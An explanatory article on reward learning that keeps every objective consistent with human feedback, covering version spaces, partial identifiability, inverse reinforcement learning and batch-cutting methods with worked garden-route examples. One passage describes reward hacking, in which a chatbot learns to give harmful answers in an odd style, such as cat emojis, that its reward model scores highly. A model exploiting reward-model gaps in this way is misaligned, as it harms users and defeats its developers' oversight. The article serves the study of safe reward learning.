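# Keeping every objective consistent with human feedback and acting safely across all of them

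## What does it mean to keep every objective that fits the feedback?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from people's reactions to behaviour, so an engineer doesn't have to write the goal down. The reactions are usually few, and many goals explain them equally well. Most systems pick one of those goals and pursue it. A smaller body of research studies systems that keep all of them, act cautiously while the goals conflict, and ask people more questions to rule some out. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's work in the 1970s on learning rules from examples.

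### Learning one objective from comparisons

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The reward function, or objective, is the rule that determines these rewards. The value of a trajectory, or course of behaviour, is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value.

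Writing a good objective is hard. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic, and point out that agents often exploit loopholes in a reward function that looked sensible to its designer. People find it easier to compare two trajectories and pick the better one than to write an objective.

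To turn comparisons into an objective, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

Here R(τ) is the value of a trajectory. If the two values are equal, either answer is equally likely, and the answer becomes more predictable as the gap grows. Training adjusts a reward model, typically a neural network, to maximise the probability of the observed answers under this formula. A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for a policy that scores well on the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the procedure as a repetition of these two phases. *UBP2* (2026), a method meant to need fewer human answers, still fits its reward parameters by maximising the same likelihood.

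The fit produces a point estimate, which is one objective chosen from the usually several that explain the answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that in general no unique reward function maximises the likelihood, although fixing the reward of a reference action makes the solution unique. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) makes the same observation about other kinds of feedback and traces it to work from 2000 on inferring rewards from demonstrations.

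### The set of objectives that fit

A method that keeps the alternatives starts from a hypothesis space Θ, which contains all the objectives the method is able to consider. Suppose a person has answered n comparisons, and in the i-th preferred trajectory pᵢ to trajectory qᵢ. Let V_θ be the value of a trajectory under objective θ. The consistent set is then

Cₙ = { θ in Θ : V_θ(pᵢ) ≥ V_θ(qᵢ) for every i from 1 to n }

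An objective belongs to the set if it agrees with every answer so far. One disagreement is enough to exclude it.

Suppose a robot can cross a garden by three routes or stay where it is. Its designers know that saving time is good and damaging the lawn is bad, but they do not know how much time a unit of damage is worth. They call this amount λ and assume only that it lies between 0 and 5. The value of a route is time saved minus λ times damage, so each λ gives one objective, and the interval from 0 to 5 is the hypothesis space.

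| Route | Time saved | Lawn damage | Value | Best of the four when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 10 − 6λ | below 0.75 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 7 − 2λ | between 0.75 and 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 − λ | between 3 and 4 |
| D (wait) | 0 | 0 | 0 | above 4 |

Before any feedback, each of the four options is best for some λ. If a person then prefers B to A, 7 − 2λ must exceed 10 − 6λ, so λ must be greater than 0.75. This shrinks the consistent set by 15 per cent, to the values between 0.75 and 5. A is no longer best for any λ in the set, but B, C and D are each still best for some. This remaining disagreement is the residual ambiguity, and it leaves the robot unable to tell whether it should move at all.

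The same answer does settle some comparisons the person wasn't asked to make. Suppose another route saves 9 and causes 5 units of damage. B ranks higher whenever λ exceeds two thirds, which is true of every objective in the set, so there is no need to ask the person about that pair.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, define such a set for reward functions with any parameters, including the weights of a neural network. Each answer either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. They prove that the set always contains the human's true objective if that objective is in the initial hypothesis space and every answer is true. Misspecification, the failure of either condition, matters here because a single false answer permanently removes the true objective.

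When value is a weighted sum of features, as with the garden routes, each comparison cuts the space of weights along a flat boundary. The remaining weights form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The procedure in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) outputs such a polytope. Demonstrations also cut the space. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a demonstration as a set of constraints, since the demonstrated trajectory has to score at least as high as every alternative from the same starting state.

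### Mitchell's version spaces

Mitchell called the consistent set the version space. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) applied it in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. The program eliminated any candidate version of a rule that conflicted with a new example. In *Generalization as search*, Mitchell (1982) then described learning from examples in general as a search through a space of hypotheses.

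His later textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* explains the idea with the example of a man called Aldo, who enjoys his water sport on some days and not on others. Six attributes, such as the sky and the wind, describe each day, giving 96 possible days. A hypothesis is a list of requirements ("sunny, with a strong wind"), and there are 973 distinct ones. Four days with known answers eliminate all but six hypotheses. On some new days, all six agree, and the learner can classify those days as confidently as if it had found the right rule. On others they split evenly, and the learner needs more data.

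Two things change when the hypotheses are objectives. First, a comparison ranks two trajectories but doesn't show whether either is good. Second, the agent has to act on the surviving objectives, so a disagreement between them matters more when it affects which action is best. For example, objectives with λ = 1 and λ = 2.5 give the garden routes quite different values, but B is best under both.

The textbook example also shows how much depends on the hypothesis space. If any collection of days could be Aldo's rule, there would be 2⁹⁶ hypotheses. However many examples the learner had seen, exactly half of the surviving hypotheses would accept any given unseen day and half would reject it, so the learner could only memorise. Similarly, if every route in the garden could have any score, the robot could learn nothing about C, D or any new route from the answer about A and B. It can generalise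 only because its designers assumed that a single λ governs every route, and a sceptic should examine that assumption first.

### Sets, posteriors and point estimates

A Bayesian learner assigns each hypothesis a probability instead of only admitting or excluding it. It starts with a prior probability and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data, which gives the posterior. Mitchell's companion chapter, *Bayesian Learning*, shows how the two approaches connect. If all hypotheses are equally probable at the start, the true one is among them, and the data contain no errors, then each of the N hypotheses that fit the data has posterior probability 1/N, and every other hypothesis has probability 0. The version space is therefore the special case of a posterior with equal weights. Every member of the set is a most probable hypothesis, so a learner that reports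 a single likeliest one has only broken a tie.

Under other assumptions the weights differ, and sometimes they should. In *Bayesian concept learning*, Murphy (2007) considers a game in which someone thinks of a rule for whole numbers up to 100 and gives 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples. Both "powers of two" and "even numbers" fit. But if the examples are drawn at random from the numbers that obey the rule, these four are almost 5,000 times more likely under "powers of two", which only 6 numbers satisfy, than under "even numbers", which 50 do. A version space does not reflect this difference, and would keep "even numbers" no matter how many powers of two were given.

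In the garden example, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(3 − 4λ)) that the person prefers B to A. With equal prior weight on all λ between 0 and 5, the posterior probability of being the best route is about 49 per cent for B and 24 per cent each for C and D. Route A keeps about 4 per cent because the person might have answered by mistake, whereas A is not the best route under any objective in the consistent set. If the person gave the same answer ten times, the set would not change, but the posterior would nearly rule out λ = 1, where ten such answers in a row have a probability of only about 4 per cent. The repeated answers provide this extra information only if people's answers actually vary in the way the formula assumes. The consistent set requires no prior and no model of how often people err, but it does not tolerate mistakes. Choosing a route from either the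 set or the posterior also requires a decision rule, such as one that guards against the worst objective in the set.

In this example, the likelihood keeps rising with λ, so the best-fitting point estimate is λ = 5, the upper end of the interval, and a robot that adopts it will wait. But λ = 2 also gives the observed answer a probability above 99 per cent, so the choice between taking route B and not moving depends on a difference in fit of less than one percentage point.

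### How a good fit can lead to a bad policy

A policy's regret is how much less value it achieves than the best policy under the same objective. If the true λ is 1, the four options are worth 4, 5, 3 and 0. The robot that waits gets 0, the worst of these, so its regret is 5, even though the objective it followed fits all the feedback perfectly.

One more comparison, between B and C, could correct this mistake. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that more data may not be enough in larger problems. They scale regret so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1, and fix a tolerated regret L. A distribution of training data counts as safe if optimizing any reward model with an average error of at most ε on that data, measured as a fraction of the reward range, produces a policy with regret below L.

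Their opening result is encouraging. If the data give some probability to every combination of state and action, a small enough ε always makes them safe. The difficulty is the size of ε. The guarantee holds when

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of policy values / range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest combination) × L

where γ is the discount factor. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2. The factor 1 − γ times the ratio of the two ranges cannot exceed 1. So if the rarest combination makes up a millionth of the data and the tolerated regret is 0.1, the average error must stay below about 7 parts in 100 million. No realistic training run gets there.

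For a fixed ε, the result is negative. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L and stays within states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can greatly overestimate the reward in that small region and still have a low average error, because it is right everywhere else. Optimisation then leads the policy into that region. Fluri and colleagues call this error-regret mismatch. If at least 1/ε policies with regret of at least L have regions that do not overlap (100 policies when ε is 0.01), no distribution of training data is safe.

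Their example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to favour refusals of dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training data cover that style, so the reward model may score harmful answers written in it highly with almost no increase in training error, and the chatbot may learn to use it. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original language model. This penalty does not restore the guarantee if, for every prompt, the original model gives some bad answer a low enough probability. That condition is easy to meet because there are so many possible answers.

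These worst-case results show that a badly behaved reward model exists among those that fit well, but not how often training finds it. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning tends to do better than the worst case, and they call their findings weak evidence about current alignment techniques. This limits the argument for keeping several objectives, but the argument still holds. The true objective also fits the data, and the emoji answer scores badly under it. A method that keeps both objectives can detect the conflict before the chatbot acts, while a single reward model cannot. Reward ensembles are a less demanding attempt at the same thing, in which a handful of reward models are trained and checked for differences. But where there is almost no feedback, a flexible hypothesis space will contain objectives that rank the possible answers in nearly every order, and a system that heeds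 all of them may reject every action.

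## How much ambiguity would remain after unlimited feedback?

One comparison left the garden robot with values of λ between 0.75 and 5. More answers would narrow that range, but not to a single value. Suppose the true λ is 2 and the person compares every pair of the four options without a mistake. Those six answers are consistent with every λ between about 1.67 and 3. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for these four options, because B is best throughout the range. It becomes harmful if a new route opens that saves 12 and causes 4 units of damage. The new route beats B only when λ is below 2.5, so the remaining objectives rank the two routes differently, and the feedback never compared them.

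### Objectives that produce the same data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of feedback as a function f that turns an objective into data. Here f(R) stands for everything a person with objective R would ever produce, given unlimited time. Two objectives R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable if

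f(R₁) = f(R₂)

Unlimited feedback can at most shrink the consistent set to the objectives it cannot distinguish from the true one. If several remain, the true objective is only partially identifiable. Let g(R) be whatever the designers want to compute from an objective R, such as its best policies. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is a simple way to build such a pair. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, with Φ = 0 wherever a trajectory ends. If an action a leads from state s to state s′, the new reward is

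R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a robot at a gate can go straight to a shed, or go to a bench and from there to either the shed or a compost heap. The trip ends at the shed or the heap, and γ is 0.5. Let the potential be 2 at the gate and 20 at the bench.

| Step | Reward under R | Added by shaping | Reward under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to shed | 4 | −2 | 2 |
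| Gate to bench | 0 | 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 | 8 |
| Bench to shed | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Bench to heap | 2 | −20 | −18 |

R and R′ rank all policies alike, although they look very different and R′ even penalises the step that R rewards most. Under R, the direct trip is worth 4, the trip to the shed via the bench is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the trip to the heap is worth 1. Under R′, they are worth 2, 3 and −1. Every trip loses exactly 2, the potential of the gate. The bench's potential cancels out, because the robot gains half of it on arrival and loses the same discounted amount when it leaves. A policy that chooses among the trips at random also loses 2, so the ranking does not change.

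### What comparisons and demonstrations leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences in value, so a person comparing whole trips from the gate would answer the same way under R and R′. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of this kind cannot rule out any potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, or determine the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach.

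Comparisons of fragments reveal more. Under objective R, the step from gate to bench is worth 0 and the step from bench to shed is worth 10, so a person asked to choose between them would usually pick the second. Under R′, the steps are worth 8 and −10, so the person would usually pick the first. If people can compare fragments of any length, including a single step against no step at all, unlimited answers determine the reward of every possible step.

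This result holds only if people make mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, as with the ten repeated answers earlier. In the garden example, a person with λ = 2 would choose B over C 73 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 2.5 would do so 62 per cent of the time, so the frequency of the answers determines λ exactly. Someone who never made mistakes would choose B every time in both cases, so their answers would show the order of the options but not the size of the gap between them.

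The result also depends on how people judge a fragment. Researchers usually assume that people add up its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the fragment departs from the best possible decisions. Both steps in the example above are optimal under both R and R′. A person who judged by regret would therefore be indifferent between them, and asking for a comparison would no longer distinguish R from R′.

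Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based answers identify an objective with the same best policies as the true one. The sum-of-rewards model does not guarantee this in some settings, such as when trips vary in length. If all comparisons are between fragments of equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no answer, but it can change whether a long trip beats a short one. Knox and colleagues also collected people's preferences in a grid world, a small simulated map, and the regret model predicted them better. Designers therefore cannot tell how much ambiguity will remain from the type of question alone.

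Demonstrations leave different ambiguities. An optimal demonstrator reveals which actions are best, but not how the others rank. Someone who always goes to the shed via the bench doesn't show whether the direct trip or the heap comes second. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones, reveals much more. With unlimited demonstrations of this kind, a learner can recover the objective up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the average. Suppose a sprinkler leaves the lawn damp half the time and flooded the other half. Rewards for damp and flooded of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4 all average 2, so no demonstration in that garden can distinguish them.

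### When the difference starts to matter

Most of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent acts in the environment where it learned. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that data from a Boltzmann-rational person are enough to rank every policy correctly in that environment. Error-free comparisons are not enough if outcomes are uncertain. For example, knowing that a person prefers a good result to a middling one, and a middling one to a bad one, doesn't settle whether the agent should accept an even chance of good or bad instead of the middling result.

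The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose a hose is worth 3 for certain. Every remaining objective favours it over the old sprinkler, which averages 2. A new sprinkler leaves the lawn damp 90 per cent of the time, so it is worth 3.6, 2 or 0.4 depending on the objective. Now one of the three objectives favours the new sprinkler, while the other two still favour the hose.

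A change in the discount factor can do the same. If γ rises to 0.9 in the gate example, going to the shed via the bench is worth 9 under R, and going directly is still worth 4. Under R′, the trip via the bench is worth 8 − 9 = −1, and the direct trip is worth 2. A robot that had settled on R′ would therefore go directly to the shed, with a regret of 5 if R is the true objective. A smaller change in γ has the same effect if the potential at the bench is larger.

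Skalse and Abate turn this into a general theorem. They measure the distance between two objectives on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. Objectives that were indistinguishable during learning can be at distance 1 if the transition probabilities later differ in even one state, or if the discount factor later differs at all in an environment where actions have consequences. The result about transitions relies on a hypothesis space in which the reward may depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. Excluding that possibility would rule out the three sprinkler objectives, but it might also rule out the true objective.

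A system that keeps the whole set cannot resolve such a conflict by asking more questions of the same kind. A different kind of feedback may resolve it, and so may the same kind from a second environment. Watching the person choose at both discount factors would separate R from R′. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of feedback always reduces the ambiguity if each distinguishes some objectives that the other does not, but they add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment.

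### The feasible reward set

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an objective from demonstrations. Its researchers have their own name for the consistent set. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the demonstrator is optimal:

{ r : J*(r) = J_E(r) }

where J*(r) is the highest expected value any policy can achieve under r, and J_E(r) is the value of the demonstrator's policy. The set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it.

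When the environment has few states, algorithms can estimate this set from a number of samples that grows at most with the square of the number of states. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that in larger environments, learning the set can require observing the demonstrator at least once in every state, even if a few known features determine all the rewards and transitions. The proof uses a problem in which every state offers actions a and b. Action b always earns 0, and action a earns the same unknown amount θ in every state, between −1 and 1. If the demonstrator always chooses a, the feasible values of θ run from 0 to 1. If the demonstrator chooses b in just one state, both actions must be equally good, so θ must be 0. An algorithm cannot determine which of these sets is right without checking every state.

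The definition causes the trouble because it excludes an objective for any flaw, however small. Lazzati and colleagues replace it with a graded measure, the difference J*(r) − J_E(r). In their example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward function that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0 is off by only 0.01, while one that gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1 is off by 1, yet the feasible set excludes both. In the problem with θ, if there are a million equally likely states and the demonstrator chooses b in one of them, θ = 1 is off by one millionth, so missing that state hardly matters.

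The algorithm takes a proposed reward function and reports whether its error is below a chosen threshold. In environments with known linear features, the number of samples it needs to learn the transitions depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Checking a candidate therefore takes far fewer samples, but the ambiguity is no smaller, because the zero reward function still passes perfectly.

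Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use several imperfect demonstrators to narrow the set of possible reward functions. Someone has to declare an upper bound ε on each demonstrator's regret. The algorithm then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's regret is within the declared bound. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the set contains the true objective if all the declared bounds are correct.

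Demonstrators don't need to be nearly optimal if their combined skills cover the task. Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the regret of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward function fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that fits one reward function by likelihood, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, they trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with five demonstrators who each knew one of five tools. Once all five had contributed, the learned scores favoured the optimal answer over a nearly optimal one in 75 per cent of cases, while the standard method averaged 32 per cent, worse than chance.

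These results are strong given that all the demonstrations were poor, but the simulated demonstrators had clean, complementary skills that real people may lack. The method also reduces the set of reward functions to a point estimate by choosing the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse. This choice scores well in these tests but discards the remaining disagreement among the reward functions.

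### An objective and its negation

So far the learner has known roughly how the person's choices relate to the objective. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the learner must also work out this relation. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the objective and the planner p is a function that turns an objective into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner sees only the policy p(R).

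Without assumptions about p, the policy places no limit on R. For any objective there is some planner that produces the observed behaviour, if only one that ignores the objective and always acts in that way. The most troubling alternative needs two minus signs. Define a planner −p that does with any objective what p would do with its negation, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R)

and the pair (−p, −R) fits the behaviour exactly as well as (p, R). In the garden, the person who preferred B to A may value time and an undamaged lawn, and choose well. Or the person may want wasted time and a ruined lawn, and reliably choose the worse route for that purpose. Both people give the same answer to every question the robot could ask. A policy that is excellent for one of them is terrible for the other.

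Scientists usually settle such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to that length in any reasonable programming language. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as an objective that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of human wants and biases would take a longer program than these absurd ones, citing the variety of human biases and disagreement across cultures about what counts as rational. The near-tie between an objective and its negation doesn't depend on this conjecture.

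More data cannot distinguish between objectives that predict the same feedback. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, draws a comparison with physics: if two theories make identical predictions, no observation changes their relative probability. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions, since either theory will do, but an agent that has to act on a person's objective needs to know which candidate objective is right.

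Resolving the remaining ambiguity requires an assumption, and most reward learning already makes one. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people pick the better option more than half the time, which rules out the negated pair. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this solution, so the dispute is about how much a learner has to assume. They call such premises normative assumptions and note that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and where those others go wrong.

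### How accurate the model of the human has to be

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour will still find the right best policies when the real person makes errors of some other kind, if in every state the person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. The person's mistakes may otherwise follow any pattern. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about how noisy the person is. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal demonstrations has no such tolerance for wrong assumptions about the person.

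People often fail to meet even the modest condition, because some of their errors are systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who plans at most four steps ahead, and so heads for a nearby reward without considering a more distant one. A learner that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In simulations, learners inferred the objective far less accurately when they made this kind of mistaken assumption than when they knew about the irrationality.

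Small errors in the learner's model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred objective. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner is wrong about the person's discount factor by any amount, or about the transition probabilities the person has in mind, the inferred objective can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one. They call this a very large error because it makes the two objectives nearly unrelated. They also prove that no continuous model of behaviour is safe against arbitrarily small deviations in the person's policy. The proof uses people whose objectives are close to zero everywhere. Such people act almost at random, so a tiny misreading can turn an objective into its negation. Skalse and Abate consider such cases unlikely and suggest excluding them.

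Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a more hopeful account. They too find a bad case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who is almost indistinguishable from the assumed model but whose objective the learner gets badly wrong. The construction is artificial, as the person deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the data. To exclude such people, Hong and colleagues assume that behaviour responds smoothly to the objective. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. The technical name is strong log-concavity, and it gives the bound

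average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where θ stands for the parameters of the objective, D measures the gap between the person's behaviour and the model in the states the person visits, and c measures how strongly the log-concavity holds. Halving the gap halves the bound.

Hong and colleagues checked this in simulations and with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's position became steadily more accurate.

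The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different hypothesis spaces. Skalse and Abate allow nearly any reward function, including extreme versions of R′ from the gate example. Hong and colleagues assume that unlimited data would identify a single θ, and in their experiments θ is one number. If the robot's designers know every reward in the gate example except the 10 for going from bench to shed, a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the inferred reward. A learner that watches choices at the gate and assumes a discount factor of 0.52 instead of 0.5 will infer a reward of about 9.6 instead of 10.

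This makes the case for modest assumptions reasonable, but that case depends on designers choosing the right few unknowns. The smoothness condition can also fail, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it does. They warn that a learner relying on the bound in such a case could be catastrophically wrong without any sign of it.

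## How is the set stored and narrowed, and what happens when an answer is wrong?

The garden robot can store its consistent set as two numbers, the lowest and the highest remaining λ. With two unknowns it needs a shape. Suppose noise matters too, and each unit of it costs an unknown amount μ between 0 and 5. Each objective is then a point in a square. If route A makes 1 unit of noise and route B makes 3, a person who prefers B to A reveals that

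7 − 2λ − 3μ ≥ 10 − 6λ − μ, which simplifies to μ ≤ 2λ − 1.5

The boundary is a straight line across the square, and the answer removes the 40 per cent of the area on one side of it.

### Polytopes and their centres

With more features in the weighted sum, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Each answer keeps the half-space on one side, and the intersection of these half-spaces is the polytope described earlier. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* simplifies this by noting that doubling every weight changes no ranking. Only the direction of the weights matters, so each objective becomes a point on a sphere, and each answer cuts the sphere along a plane through its centre.

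A computer stores the polytope as a list of inequalities, one per answer. To check whether all the objectives in the polytope rank a new pair of trajectories the same way, it can solve two linear programs, which find the largest and smallest difference in value that the inequalities allow. If both differences have the same sign, the answer is already known.

Sometimes the robot also needs one representative objective from the set, for instance to keep moving while it learns. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020), a robot moves according to its current guess while a person nudges it in a better direction. Each nudge cuts away part of the polytope. If the guess is near a corner, the cut may remove only a sliver, so the method uses a guess near the middle.

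The middle of the polytope can be defined in several ways. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) rejects the centre of mass because computing it can be #P-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm is known. The centre of the largest ball that fits inside the polytope doesn't guarantee how much each cut removes. Both works therefore use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside, which is quick to compute and guarantees a minimum rate of shrinkage. This guarantee limits how many corrections the robot can need. If the person's corrections are right and the robot still needs more than this limit, the hypothesis space does not contain the true objective.

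Another option is to store a sample of the set. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) keeps a collection of weighted points on the sphere and updates it after each answer. The average of these points can be misleading. If one answer cuts the sphere at right angles to the true direction, the average of the remaining points lies exactly in the true direction, even though half the sphere is left. The method therefore measures how closely each point aligns with the true direction and averages those scores. With three features, the average score in this example is 0.5 out of a possible 1, which reflects the uncertainty that remains after one answer.

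### Batch cutting with neural networks

Neural network objectives don't form a polytope. A network's score depends on its weights in a complicated way, so the boundary of each cut is curved and the set may fall into separate pieces. The computer can still store the list of answers and check any given network against it. The hard part is finding networks that pass. (For objectives written as short programs, a constraint solver can do the searching.)

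Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting, the method of Xie and colleagues, keeps the list of answers together with 16 sampled networks, which start with random weights. A planner simulates many possible motions and chooses among them using the average of the 16 rewards. The program then cuts the resulting trajectories into segments and looks for pairs of segments that divide the networks. If n₁ of the M networks prefer the first segment and n₂ prefer the second, the disagreement score is

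4 × n₁ × n₂ / M²

The score is 0 when all the networks agree and 1 when they split evenly. In most of the experiments, a pair had to score above 0.75 to be shown to the person, so at least five of the 16 networks had to be in the minority. The person answers these questions in batches of ten.

For every objective θ, let V(θ) be the number of answers in the batch that θ matches. Xie and colleagues call each match a vote. The strict rule keeps θ only if V(θ) = 10, which gives the same set as ten separate cuts.

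To find new members, the program adjusts the old networks' weights using gradient methods, which follow a slope towards better solutions. A vote count jumps between whole numbers and has no slope to follow, so Xie and colleagues replace each jump with a smooth curve. The program then discards any networks that fail the exact check and replaces them with slightly altered copies of those that pass.

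The 16 networks are a sparse sample of the set, because each has more than 130,000 weights and 16 points cannot cover a space that large. An altered copy may also lie outside the set. The proofs about batch cutting apply to the full set defined by the answers, so they do not guarantee that any of the 16 networks is close to the true objective. The robot acts on the average of the 16, so their disagreement affects which questions it asks but does not make it more cautious.

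### How many questions the strict version needs

Suppose all the answers are true and the hypothesis space contains the true objective. Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving objective mispredicts at most a share ε of the person's answers after a number of questions of order

ζ × (d log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) × log(1/ε)

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the hypothesis space is. It is the largest number of comparisons for which every possible pattern of answers matches some objective in the space. In the original garden, with λ as the only unknown, d is 1. If two routes tie at some λ in the range, some values of λ favor one route and some favor the other, so either answer is possible. Two such pairs of routes have at most two ties, which divide the range into at most three parts, so at least one of the four possible patterns of answers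 never occurs.

The disagreement coefficient ζ measures how much nearly right objectives can disagree. Among objectives that mispredict at most a given share of answers, it takes the share of comparisons on which at least two of them differ and divides it by the permitted error. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio at any error level. In the garden, objectives that mispredict at most 1 per cent of answers differ on at most 2 per cent of comparisons, a ratio of at most 2, because nearly right values of λ lie just above or below the true one and differ only over pairs that tie at a value between them. In a very flexible space, each nearly right objective may be wrong about something different, so that together they dispute almost every comparison. The coefficient is then very large, and carefully chosen questions have little advantage over random ones.

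In the proof, each batch is large enough that any objective matching all its answers can be wrong about at most a share 1/(2ζ) of the comparisons on which the objectives disagree. By the definition of ζ, the remaining objectives can then disagree on at most half as many comparisons as before, so reducing the error from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes about seven more batches. For the same reduction, the standard bound on the number of randomly chosen questions rises a hundredfold.

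The formula explains the trend for the networks in the experiments but not the actual numbers. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least comparable to its number of weights, so the proof would require batches far larger than ten. A small ε also limits only the share of mispredicted comparisons, and Fluri and colleagues showed that an objective can be right almost everywhere and still lead to a policy with high regret.

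### Why one false answer is fatal

Under the strict rule, the true objective cannot return once a false answer has removed it, because later cuts only shrink the set.

Suppose λ is really 2. The person correctly prefers B to A, then mistakenly picks C over B, which implies that λ is at least 3. A third answer, correctly preferring C to waiting, lowers the upper limit to 4. The robot now believes that λ is between 3 and 4, where C is always best, so it will take C, worth 2, instead of B, worth 3. The robot has no sign of the error, because the set still has members and they agree. It also will not ask about B and C again, since it asks only when members disagree.

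Rare mistakes are enough to cause this. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one of 100 answers is false is 63 per cent. Sometimes no objective fits both the true and false answers, which at least reveals the problem. But this is less likely with a flexible hypothesis space, which usually contains some strange objective that fits them all.

### A cut that allows for mistakes

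The remedy is to require fewer votes. The designers assume that at most a share γ of the answers in any batch are false. From a batch of N answers, the conservative cut keeps every objective with

V(θ) ≥ (1 − γ)N, with the right-hand side rounded down

The true objective matches every true answer, so it always gets the required number of votes if the assumption holds. In an example from Xie and colleagues, one of the three answers in a batch is false. Requiring three votes removes the true objective, but requiring two keeps it. The method works without identifying the false answer.

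With N = 10 and γ = 0.2, an objective needs eight votes. Suppose the robot asks about ten pairs of routes that tie at λ = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and so on up to 4.75. Each answer indicates whether λ is above or below the tie. The true λ is still 2, but the person wrongly puts it above 2.25 and above 2.75, and answers the other eight correctly.

| λ between | Votes | Strict cut | Conservative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
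| 1.25 and 1.75 | 7 | removed | removed |
| 1.75 and 2.25 (contains the true value) | 8 | removed | kept |
| 2.25 and 2.75 | 9 | removed | kept |
| 2.75 and 3.25 | 10 | kept | kept |
| 3.25 and 3.75 | 9 | removed | kept |
| 3.75 and 4.25 | 8 | removed | kept |
| 4.25 and 4.75 | 7 | removed | removed |

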